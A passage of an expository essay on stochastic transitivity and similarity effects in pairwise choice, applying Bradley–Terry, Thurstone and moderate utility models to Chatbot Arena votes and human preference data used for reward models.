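Researchers have found many violations of strong stochastic transitivity outside such carefully chosen pairs. In 1971, Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. According to Rieskamp and colleagues, 46% of the possible sets of three celebrities violated strong stochastic transitivity. The rate was 25% in a 1961 study of gambles for money and 26% in a 1962 study of gambles for cigarettes.

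These percentages are hard to interpret because chance alone can cause violations. If people chose entirely at random, a quarter of the sets would form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the other three quarters, strong transitivity requires the first option to beat the last by the largest margin, which would happen only a third of the time. Random choice would therefore violate strong transitivity in about 75% of sets (¼ + ¾ × ⅔). A rate of 46% could come partly from noisy data on celebrities that people like about equally, so the important question is whether the violations occur where similarity would predict them.

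In 1994, Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini looked for such a pattern by reanalysing several earlier data sets. They argued that when two options are similar in one attribute, people pay more attention to their other differences. For example, if two jobs pay about the same, people care more about which has the shorter commute. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate the effect with three gambles from a 1992 study by Mellers and three other researchers.

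| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 | 87.0 cents |
| B | 5% | $17.50 | 87.5 cents |
| C | 9% | $9.70 | 87.3 cents |

People preferred gamble A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. Strong transitivity then requires them to prefer A to C at least 72% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model would predict 79%. They actually preferred A to C only 51% of the time. The clearest preference was for B, a 5% chance of $17.50, over C, a 9% chance of $9.70, although the two have similar chances of winning and almost the same average payout. Mellers and Biagini propose that 5% and 9% seem much alike, so people concentrate on the prizes, and B's looks much better. In their account, people give the prizes less weight when comparing A with C because the chances of winning differ a lot.

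The result was similar whether or not people played the gambles for real money. The original study asked how strongly people preferred one gamble to the other, and Rieskamp and colleagues converted the answers into proportions, so the percentages are not counts of choices. If we take the proportions at face value, they also violate moderate stochastic transitivity, since 51% is less than 59%. Such violations seem to be unusual. He and Natenzon quote a review by Rieskamp and colleagues, which found that moderate transitivity often holds and strong transitivity frequently fails.

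B and C are also hardly near-identical, since one prize is almost twice the other. The gambles support the idea that similarity in one attribute can make a preference based on another clearer, but they do not show how people choose when every attribute is almost the same.

Strong transitivity can also fail in animals. He and Natenzon cite a 2015 experiment in which female túngara frogs chose between male calls that differed in speed and attractiveness. The frogs preferred call B to call A 63% of the time, A to C 84% of the time, and B to C 69% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%. The frogs presumably did not deliberate over trade-offs, but their options also differed in more than one way. Choices between Duffy and Smith's lines, which differed only in length, hardly ever violated strong transitivity.

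### Two recordings of Beethoven

Another famous objection concerns choices among three options, two of which are nearly identical. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu imagined a music lover who chooses a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony more often than one of Debussy's quartet. Someone then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra with a different conductor. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit Debreu with anticipating the best-known violation of Luce's model.

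In Luce's model, the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total strength of all the options on offer. Suppose the music lover chooses Beethoven over Debussy 60% of the time, so their strengths are 60 and 40. If the second Beethoven recording also has a strength of 60, the total is 160, and Debussy's share falls from 40% to 25%. More plausibly, the music lover first decides between the composers and then between the conductors. Debussy would then keep its 40%, and each Beethoven recording would get 30%. This would make Debussy the most frequent choice of the three, even though the music lover would usually choose either Beethoven recording over Debussy if offered only those two.

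Debreu's objection led Becker, Degroot and Marschak to run an experiment, reported in *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects* (2007, a reissue of their 1963 paper). They illustrate it with a person who picks tea over a single cup of coffee 60% of the time and is then offered one cup of tea and two cups of coffee. Luce's model gives tea a share of 60/140, or 43%, so the person would now take coffee more often than tea. Becker and colleagues find this hard to believe. On the rival view, the two cups of coffee split the choices that one cup would have received, and tea stays at 60%. The experiment tested these two predictions with wagers instead of drinks, although the paper's title suggests a direct test of the coin-flip claim.

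The experiment tested how often people choose tea from a tray with one cup of tea and two cups of coffee. Under both views, the two cups of coffee are interchangeable and people should choose each equally often. Even a decisive result for one view would not show whether people choose at random between two very similar options when nothing else is on offer, so the experiment is not evidence for the coin-flip claim.

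### Differences that people notice and care about

Similar options produce a clear preference when people can notice the remaining difference and it favours one option. The bell meets both conditions, as does the extra cent in a choice between five cents and six, or a lottery with both a better chance and a larger prize. The shared attributes cancel out, leaving little reason to choose the other option.

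Luce's neighbouring cups of coffee don't meet the first condition, because nobody can taste a hundredth of a cube of sugar. Similarity makes small differences easier to notice, but very small ones are still hard to notice. In the table for Tversky and Russo's rectangles, people choose the larger of two rectangles with the same shape 83% of the time when the areas differ by 5%, but only 59% of the time when they differ by 1%. As the difference shrinks to zero, the rate falls to 50% whether the shapes are similar or different.

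Debreu's recordings can fail the second condition, because a listener may hear at once that one conductor takes the symphony faster and still not know which version to buy. Savage's bicycles could also fail it if the shop owner had brought out a second one in another colour instead of one with a bell. The child would see the difference immediately but might hesitate between red and blue for as long as between a bicycle and a pony.

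## Are votes between near-identical AI answers close to random?

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes and ranks the language models by the resulting scores.

Many of the models are close relatives, such as two releases of the same model a few months apart. If people choose almost at random between similar things, their votes on relatives should split nearly evenly. But if they behave like Savage's child choosing between the two bicycles, they should favour the better relative more often than its score predicts. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million votes that users cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024.

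### Relatives and unrelated pairs

Bakshi and colleagues used public names and documentation to sort the pairs of models into four classes before looking at any votes. Version pairs are releases of one model from different dates, such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4. Size pairs are models of the same generation but different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Same-lab pairs are models of different generations from one developer. All other pairs count as unrelated.

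The researchers then allowed the Bradley–Terry curve to be steeper or flatter for each class:

log-odds that x beats y = k × (s_x − s_y)

They set the decisiveness multiplier k to 1 for unrelated pairs, the reference group, and estimated the other three multipliers together with the scores. A multiplier above 1 means that votes are more lopsided than expected from the scores. Giving every pair its own multiplier would not work, because a lopsided vote could then reflect either a large difference in score or a large multiplier.

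The main estimates exclude ties and any pair with fewer than 50 decisive votes (votes for one of the two answers), which leaves 1.14 million votes. A repeat of the analysis uses a smaller set of votes from 2025, which covers 53 newer models. The table gives 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Class | Pairs, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
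| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Same lab, different generations | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 | 1 |

In the earlier votes, the closer the relationship, the larger the multiplier. The 2025 results suggest the same pattern but are much less certain, because they come from about a thirteenth as many votes. In that data, the multiplier for versions could easily be 1.

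The two Llama 3 models are an example of a multiplier above 1. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other models imply only 60.3%. On the log-odds scale, the larger model's lead was 0.61 instead of the predicted 0.42, or about 1.45 times as large. With this many votes, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Bakshi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for every pair with at least three opponents in common. For unrelated pairs, the log-odds in direct votes averaged 0.99 times what the shared opponents implied, so one score per model worked well. The average was 1.28 times for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for same-lab pairs.

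### A sharper vote can still be close to even

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted choice rate of 55% only to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. If two models have equal scores, the predicted rate stays at 50% whatever the multiplier is. In two of the data sets that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, the scores of related models differed by about 0.5 on average. With that difference, the predicted rate for the stronger model is 62% in the standard model and 66% with a multiplier of 1.37, so the weaker one would still win about a third of the decisive votes.

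The Arena results are therefore compatible with the claim that votes between nearly tied models are coin flips, because the rate still approaches 50% as the scores converge. But they count against extending that claim to near-copies. Votes between related models are often close because the models are about equally strong, and their similarity seems to make the votes less random than the models' scores suggest.

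AI judges also agree much more about some pairs of related models than about others. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), several language models compared answers from different pairs of models. They agreed least about Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 14B, and most about GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma 3 4B. The models in each of these pairs come from the same developer, so being related does not by itself make a comparison easy or hard. The two Qwen models are probably much closer in ability than the models in the other pairs.

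### More ties and clearer winners

Voters also declare more ties between related models. In the 2023–24 votes, 44% of votes on version pairs and 43% on size pairs were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. The gap mostly remained when Bakshi and colleagues compared pairs whose scores were about equally close, so it is not just because related models have similar scores.

More ties and sharper votes can occur together, because a voter can decide whether the answers differ enough to vote on before deciding which is better. Two versions of a model will often give practically the same answer, which leads to a tie. When their answers do differ, the difference may favour the better version more consistently than a difference between unrelated models would.

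Suppose the stronger model in a pair leads by 0.5. If the models are unrelated, 100 votes might produce 35 ties, 40 wins for the stronger model and 25 for the weaker one. If they are versions of one model, with a multiplier of 1.37, the result might be 44 ties, 37 wins for the stronger model and 19 for the weaker one. The stronger model then wins fewer votes but a larger share of the votes that aren't ties, 66% instead of 62%.

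The result therefore depends on how ties are counted. In this example, if each tie counts as half a win for both models, the stronger one scores nearly the same against an unrelated model (58%) as against its relative (59%). When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties this way in the real data, the three multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A statistical model that estimates the frequency of ties separately gave 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13. So the evidence that voters separate versions especially sharply is weaker than it appears from the figure of 1.37.

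A similar pattern appears when several people judge the same answers. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had declared a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well.

A tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good overall. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of Arena votes and found that ties were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. Ties were over a third more common for requests that an AI model had rated as very easy, and for highly objective ones, probably because both models then give much the same correct answer. Bakshi and colleagues likewise found more ties between models that word their answers similarly. Near-identical answers seem to produce ties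 much more reliably than similar overall strength does.

Some ties don't express indifference. Arena users can vote that both answers are bad, and many analyses count these votes as ties. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 17.0% of votes in a recent period were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ordinary ties.

### Similar answers or divided voters?

Family relationships are only a rough guide to how similar two models' answers are, so Bakshi and colleagues also measured the similarity of the text itself. In the 2025 data, the multiplier rose by about 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording. Once they took wording into account, the family classes added almost nothing. In a set of answers from 2024, similar formatting, such as bullet points, predicted decisive votes better than similar wording did. The family classes still helped in that set. Similarity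 in meaning mattered less in both sets.

These measures are averages over all the answers from a pair of models, so they don't show that a voter finds it easier to choose between two particular answers that look alike.

Differences among voters could produce the same results, as with the 100 children who all liked bells but disagreed about ponies. If two versions of a model are both chatty, voters can't choose between them on style, so the more accurate one usually wins. When a chatty model faces a terse one, many people vote on style, so a gain in accuracy changes the result less. Bakshi and colleagues say they can't separate this explanation from an effect of similarity on the individual voter.

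The mix of requests could also affect the multipliers, because related models tend to be good at the same things. When the researchers sorted requests into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score for each topic, the multipliers did not shrink. But a topic can still contain both easy and hard requests, or requests that suit one family of models.

An experiment with AI judges, similar to Debreu's example of the two Beethoven recordings, suggests that the mix of requests does matter. Bakshi and colleagues had four language models choose the best of three answers to each of 200 requests. The third answer came either from a relative of one of the first two models or from an unrelated model of similar strength, and they compared the results. When they pooled all the requests, the relative took votes mainly from the model it was related to, which raised the other original model's odds against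 that model by about 10%. When they compared choices within each request, the average increase was only about 3% and could have been zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

There are also few related pairs. The 17 version pairs come from 12 families of models, and 3 of those pairs are between GPT-3.5 releases. Arena doesn't pair models at random. It often shows new models against their predecessors, though dropping each model's first four weeks did not reduce the multiplier for versions. In a separate data set with randomized pairings, the multiplier for the only size pair was 1.47, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.37.

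To test whether the multipliers help predict new votes, Bakshi and colleagues used those from the 2023–24 votes to predict the winners of decisive votes between relatives in the 2025 data. The predictions improved very slightly, but the margin of error included a clear loss of accuracy. The researchers had also already analysed the 2025 votes, so this was not a fresh test. With scores estimated only from votes between unrelated models, the best single multiplier for all relatives in the 2025 data was 1.11, with a plausible range of 0.89 to 1.28. A multiplier of 1.1 would change a typical choice rate between relatives by only about one percentage point, which is difficult to detect.

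### Two answers to the same request

One model's win rate against another over many requests doesn't show how random repeated votes on a single pair of answers would be. Llama 3 70B might have a 65% chance of winning on every request, or it might be certain to win on 65% of requests and certain to lose on the rest. The same ambiguity arises with people, where a split vote could come from wavering individuals or a divided population. Arena's data can't distinguish the two cases for requests, because users normally judge a particular pair of answers only once.

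Developers who train reward models need to know about individual answers. Their data often include pairs of answers that the same model wrote to the same request, and these are about as close to near-copies as ordinary training data get. Bakshi and colleagues looked for an effect of similarity in such pairs, using a 2020 data set in which trained workers compared summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Many summaries appeared in several comparisons, so the researchers could estimate each summary's quality instead of using an average for the model that wrote it.

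Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24) for two summaries by the same model, using comparisons between human and AI summaries as the reference. This looks like the Arena effect, but when they analysed the data in two parts, the multipliers were 1.02 and 1.08, neither clearly different from 1. Among pairs of AI summaries, votes were less decisive when the two texts were more similar, the opposite of the pattern in Arena. That would fit the idea in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) that people overlook differences when a comparison demands too much attention. Bakshi and colleagues consider the result inconclusive, partly because their method's errors on simulated data were about half as large as the estimated effect.

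### When one answer is only slightly better

Annotators who compare AI answers often report how strongly they prefer one. If close choices are nearly random, annotators should be less consistent when they say "slightly better" than when they say "much better".

The most direct test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had called it much better.

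A repeat rate of 59% is less random than it looks, because someone who picks their favourite 71% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice in only about 59% of cases (0.71² + 0.29²). By the same calculation, a repeat rate of 74% corresponds to picking the favourite about 85% of the time. The samples are too small to be sure of either figure, or that the two groups really differ. The researchers also chose pairs of answers that differed substantially, so "slightly better" here describes a near tie between different answers, and the experiment doesn't test near-copies.

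Agreement between different people is also modest. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that new annotators judging pairs from an older data set matched the original choice 59% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared arguments agreed with each other 56% of the time and were more consistent on pairs that an AI judge had rated as clearly different in quality.

#### Agreement that the filter guarantees

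Much higher figures come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of over 40,000 answer pairs that Nvidia released in 2025. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports how often one annotator's choice matched the others' when the others agreed with each other. It matched 96.35% of the time when the others had a weak preference, and 100% of the time when their preference was moderate or strong.

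These figures are weak evidence of how people judge close calls, because Nvidia had already removed most of the disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points. A rating of −1 can therefore survive beside two ratings of 1, but not beside a rating of 2. If any of the three remaining ratings is stronger than "slightly better", all three annotators must agree on which answer is better, so the filtering guaranteed the 100% figure.

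Such a filter can create agreement out of random choices. If five annotators each toss a coin between "slightly better" and "slightly worse", at least three of them will always agree, and the filtered ratings will be unanimous. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a similar filter on an earlier data set. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raw ratings scored 0.49. The score rose to 0.88 after they removed outliers, pairs with large disagreements and pairs without a clear overall preference.

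In the same data set, annotators who compared two answers with the same helpfulness rating side by side still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. This could reflect real preferences, coin tosses or a mixture, because these preferences were filtered too. If annotators tossed coins between the two "slightly better" options, the filter would produce a consistent preference in 25% of cases with three annotators, 62.5% with four and 100% with five.

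#### Disagreement that is not random

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) studied the individual ratings behind two data sets, including those that the usual filters remove. They read samples of the disagreements and judged that over 75% involved differences in taste or unclear requests. The most common cause was length. One annotator might like a detailed answer to a question about whether to give someone a gold or a silver necklace, while another prefers two sentences. When annotators are divided like this, their pooled votes can split evenly.

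However, Zhang and colleagues left out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Choices are most likely to be random in those cases, so we can't use their estimate to work out how much of the disagreement about close calls is due to taste.

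## Which assumptions of linear pairwise models fail?

Suppose people choose answer A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these two rates determine how often people choose A over C. Multiplying the odds, 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1, gives 3.5 to 1, so people should choose A over C 78% of the time. Equivalently, the log-odds of A over C are the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C.

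Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the statistician I. J. Good with proposing this rule in 1955. They also show the converse, that the Bradley–Terry model must hold if log-odds always add along a chain. This is because any option can serve as the zero point, with every other option scored by its log-odds against it, and the log-odds of A over C then equal A's score minus C's.

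Similarity can break the rule in two opposite directions. In one, undetected differences flatten the curve near zero, so choices between neighbouring options are more random than the model predicts. In Luce's row of 401 coffee cups, the log-odds of the first cup over the last were 4, which the model divides into 400 steps of 0.01. But if the drinker cannot taste a hundredth of a cube of sugar, every step is zero and the steps cannot add up to 4.

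Choices between Savage's bicycles are less random than a linear model predicts. Comparing each bicycle with the pony implies that the bell adds 0.08 to the log-odds, but the direct choice between the two bicycles implies that it adds 4.6. Arena votes on related models deviate in the same direction, though much less. Bakshi and colleagues report a case where the scores gave a preview version of Yi-Large a 55% chance of beating the standard version, but it won 65% of the 229 decisive votes between them.

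### Letting the data choose the curve

A difference-based model can accommodate a flat stretch near zero fairly easily, because it can use any curve that never falls. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, estimates the curve along with the scores. The method starts with ordinary Bradley–Terry scores and fits such a curve to the observed win rates, averaging the rates wherever they are out of order. For example, if pairs with a score difference of 0.2 have a win rate of 55% and an equal number of pairs with a difference of 0.3 have 53%, the curve is flat at 54% between them. The method then re-estimates the scores using the new curve and repeats both steps.

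The curve can also be flat at exactly 50%. Every result appears twice in the data, once from each side. If an option slightly ahead in score wins only 48% of the time, its lower-scoring rival wins 52%. These rates are out of order, so the method averages them to 50%. A curve like this could describe a coffee drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups but has a clear preference between the first and the last.

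Yamasaki interprets such ties as a sign that there are too few data to rank the options, so a flat stretch does not prove that people cannot tell them apart. The method can also get stuck on a poor solution when searching for the best scores, because the curve is no longer logistic. The curve can reach 0% or 100%, and a single upset then counts as an infinitely bad prediction under the usual logarithmic measure of error.

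No curve can explain the bicycle example, since every difference-based model implies strong stochastic transitivity. Even choices that satisfy strong transitivity may not fit any difference-based model. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows this with an example about four cars. They travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and their comfort declines in the same order. Buyers always choose a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre than the alternative. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some randomness.

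Suppose buyers choose car 1 over car 2 75% of the time, and car 3 over car 4 62.5% of the time. In a difference-based model, the score difference between cars 1 and 2 must be larger than the one between cars 3 and 4. It follows that the difference between cars 1 and 3 must be larger than the one between cars 2 and 4. But buyers choose car 1 over car 3 only 87.5% of the time, while they always choose car 2 over car 4 because car 2 goes 12 kilometres further. The model fails because fuel economy decides some comparisons and does not affect others.

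### Dividing the difference by a distance

The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, keeps one value per option but adds a distance for each pair:

P(x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y))

Here u is an option's value, F is an increasing function with F(−t) = 1 − F(t), and d measures how different the two options are. The distance d must be the same in both directions, and the distance between two options can't exceed the total distance through a third. If d is 1 for every pair, the model becomes difference-based.

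This solves the bicycle problem. If F is the normal curve Φ, the 99% choice rate between the two bicycles requires a ratio of 2.33, and the 52% rate against the pony requires a ratio of 0.05. The plain bicycle and the pony have the same value, so the difference in value is the same in both comparisons, and the bicycle with the bell must be about 46 times as far from the pony as from the plain bicycle.

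He and Natenzon proved that a set of choice rates fits this model if and only if it satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity. One half of the proof is short. Suppose x is worth at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z. The difference in value between x and z is the sum of the two smaller differences, while the distance between x and z is at most the sum of the two smaller distances. Dividing one sum by the other can't give less than the smaller of the two separate ratios. People must therefore choose x over z at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates. For the other half, He and Natenzon show how to construct suitable values and distances for any finite set of options that satisfies the condition. (Their version of moderate transitivity is very slightly stricter than the usual one, but no finite amount of data could distinguish the two.)

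The theorem completes a series of results linking models to conditions researchers can check in the data. Each model in the table is a special case of the one below it.

| Model | Condition on choice rates |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Log-odds add along every chain |
| Difference-based, any rising curve | The order of the choice rates fits some set of score differences |
| One score per option, combined in any consistent way | Strong stochastic transitivity |
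| Moderate utility | Moderate stochastic transitivity |
| Moderate utility without the rule about detours | If x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, x beats z at least half the time |

Moderate transitivity still rules out many patterns of choice. He and Natenzon counted the possible orderings of the choice rates from highest to lowest. With three options, moderate transitivity allows two thirds of the orderings that satisfy the condition in the table's last row, but with five options it allows fewer than one in 17.

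Nevertheless, Shah and colleagues found that moderate transitivity alone hardly helps to estimate choice rates. In the worst case, any method does almost as badly as it would with no assumptions. For example, if 50 evenly matched chess players each face 50 weaker players who are also evenly matched with one another, moderate transitivity allows each of the 2,500 pairings between the groups to have any win rate above 50%. Results from one pairing therefore provide almost no information about the others. Predicting choices with the moderate utility model requires further information about the distances, such as the options' attributes.

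Even this model doesn't fit some choices, perhaps including those among the three gambles that Rieskamp and colleagues discuss. Groups can violate moderate transitivity even when every member is consistent. If a third of voters rank three candidates ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote.

### Noise that both options share

Thurstone's law already contains a suitable distance, the standard deviation of the difference between two fluctuating impressions. If both impressions have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, this distance is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), so

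P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

Case V sets the correlation ρ to zero for every pair. If ρ is 0.99 instead, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks to a tenth, and the same difference in value has ten times the effect. A child's enthusiasm for cycling may change from day to day, but it changes for both bicycles at once, so it cancels out when the child compares them but not when the child compares a bicycle with a pony. A correlation of 0.9995 between the bicycles, and none between a bicycle and the pony, would produce the rates of 99% and 52%.

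Bakshi and colleagues use the same formula to interpret their decisiveness multipliers. Compared with unrelated pairs, whose correlation is ρ₀, a pair with correlation ρ has a multiplier of

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

The multiplier of 1.37 for versions of one model implies that their noise has a correlation of 0.47 if unrelated models share no noise, or 0.63 if the noise of unrelated models has a correlation of 0.3.

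Bakshi and colleagues also looked for shared noise in the PRISM data set, in which 1,396 people rated two to four AI answers shown together. The unexplained parts of the ratings had a correlation of 0.50 for two versions of one model, 0.27 for two sizes and 0.14 for unrelated models. With these figures, the formula gives a multiplier of 1.31 for versions, close to the Arena estimate, but only 1.09 for sizes, where the Arena estimate was 1.26. So shared noise exists, but it may not explain the whole effect.

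Researchers need such extra evidence because pairwise choices can't reveal the correlations. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proved that infinitely many combinations of average values and correlations produce the same pairwise rates. For example, if all the options have the same average value, every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations are.

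Choices among three options do contain this information. Suppose two near-copies and one very different option all have the same average value. If their noise is independent, people pick each option a third of the time. If the near-copies share almost all their noise, people pick each copy about 25% of the time and the different option about 50%, as in Debreu's example of the recordings. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that three-way choices are enough to determine all the averages and correlations, up to changes that don't affect any choice.

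### An example with a noise floor

In this invented example, a person chooses between laptops that differ in speed and battery life. On average, the person values a unit of speed at 2 and a unit of battery life at 1, but both weights vary independently from one choice to the next with a standard deviation of 1. Each comparison also contains noise unrelated to the attributes, with a standard deviation of 1.

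Let h = (h₁, h₂) be the differences in speed and battery life. The average difference in value is w·h = 2h₁ + h₂. The fluctuating weights contribute a variance of |h|² = h₁² + h₂², and the other noise contributes 1. The choice rate is therefore

P = Φ(w·h / √(1 + |h|²))

The table compares this formula with two simpler ones. The linear pairwise model leaves out the fluctuating weights, and the formula in the last column leaves out the other noise.

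| Attribute difference h | Difference in value | Choice rate | Linear pairwise model, Φ(w·h) | No noise floor, Φ(w·h / \|h\|) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0) | 0.1 | 54% | 54% | 98% |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | 81% | 84% | 98% |
| (5, 0) | 10 | 97.5% | Almost 100% | 98% |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| (5, −8) | 2 | 58% | 98% | 58% |

The last two pairs have the same difference in value, but the person chooses the better laptop 92% of the time in one pair and only 58% in the other. A laptop that is one unit faster and otherwise identical is an easy choice. If it is five units faster but has eight units less battery life, the choice depends heavily on how much the person cares about each attribute at that moment. A linear pairwise model fitted only to such trade-offs would predict 58% for the easy choice too.

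The value of each laptop is always an exact weighted sum of its attributes, so the linear-in-features assumption holds and only the difference-based assumption fails. With the two door keys, the linear-in-features assumption failed and the difference-based assumption held.

The constant 1 in the formula is a noise floor, which makes choices approach random as the attribute difference shrinks to zero. Without it, only the direction of the difference would matter, and a speed advantage of 0.05 would have the same effect as one of 5. He and Natenzon's model has no floor because they assume that mixing two options with equal amounts of a third leaves the choice rate unchanged. Such a model makes sense for a choice between a bicycle and the same bicycle with a bell, but not for one between lines that differ by one pixel. He and Natenzon acknowledge that economists often add independent noise when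 estimating such models, and that this noise violates the models' assumptions.

In this example, the floor also keeps the linear pairwise model nearly correct when attribute differences are well below 1, because it accounts for almost all the noise there. The model becomes less accurate as the differences grow, especially when they offset each other.

He and Natenzon divide the distance between two options into a vertical part, which reflects a difference in quality, and a horizontal part, which reflects a trade-off. A larger vertical part always makes the choice clearer, and a larger horizontal part always makes it less clear. The differences (1, 0) and (5, −8) have the same vertical part, but the horizontal part of the second is 21 times as large.

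The two parts can be hard to tell apart. In 1989, a Ford sales training video praised the Taurus for having 11 cubic feet more passenger room than the Honda Accord. Using published estimates of car demand, He and Natenzon found that the difference between the two models was mostly horizontal, so buyers disagreed about which was better.

### Small differences and hidden ones

A pair's choices can also be unusually random because people don't look closely enough. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing describes the log-odds that someone chooses x over y as

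η + β × (R_x − R_y)

Here R is the value the person would give an option after careful thought. The attention multiplier β is small when the difference between the options is hard to find. The default η covers influences unrelated to R, such as a habit of choosing the left option.

A nearly even vote can then mean either that the difference is small or that it is hidden. A difference of 0.1 with an attention multiplier of 1 and a difference of 5 with a multiplier of 0.02 both give log-odds of 0.1, so people choose the better option 52.5% of the time in either case. The difference between the two door keys is hidden when someone has to judge them by eye. Xing is particularly concerned about AI answers that are fluent but subtly misleading.

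#### A fit that reverses the true order

Xing proposes checking whether the log-odds around every loop of comparisons sum to zero. For three options, this means adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Bradley–Terry scores can fit the choices exactly if and only if every such sum is zero. The sums are zero when there are no defaults and attention is the same for every pair, because attention then only changes the scale, but they are generally not zero when attention varies between pairs.

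A model can pass this test even if its scores don't measure considered value. For example, if people have a consistent bias toward concise answers, the model can include that bias in each answer's score, and the sums will still be zero.

When the test fails, a Bradley–Terry model can rank the options in the wrong order even if most people choose correctly in every pair. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and people compare each pair equally often. The table uses one of Xing's cases.

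| Pair | True difference | Attention | Actual choice rate | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks B above A. A Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins when every pair is compared equally often. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins about 120 times and B about 128 times. B wins more often because people notice its advantage over C much more easily than A's larger advantage over C. Collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

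#### Why choices can't separate value from attention

A more flexible model does not solve this problem. Suppose people choose x over y 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1. The difference in value could be 1 with an attention multiplier of 1, or 10 with a multiplier of 0.1. It could even be −1, if a default of 2 in favour of x outweighs y's higher value. Xing proves that any set of values can fit any set of choice rates if the defaults are free to vary. Without defaults, the choices show which option in each pair is better but not by how much.

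Xing suggests also recording how long people take to decide. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their response times reflected the size of the difference. But the experiment did not include large differences that people overlooked, so we can't tell from these data whether someone who misses an error in an AI answer would decide quickly or hesitate as long as they would over a real tie.

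The experiment shows that sensitivity varies greatly between people. The same difference in angle changed the most sensitive participant's log-odds six times as much as the least sensitive participant's. A model that fits one curve to everyone would not capture this variation.

#### Do people overlook differences between near-copies?

If near-copies are hard to tell apart, a low attention multiplier β should make votes on them less decisive. Bakshi and colleagues point out that Arena votes on near-copies are more decisive. This counts against the idea that people overlook most differences between related models, but it doesn't refute Xing's formula, which allows β to be higher for near-copies. That would happen if their shared wording made the remaining differences stand out. When there is no default, β plays the same role as Bakshi and colleagues' decisiveness multiplier k and as 1/d in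 the moderate utility model.

The main Arena estimates may also miss some inattention because they leave out ties. People who saw no difference may have called a tie, leaving mostly voters who had noticed one. The inconclusive results for AI-written summaries fit Xing's account better.

### Testing whether one score per option is enough

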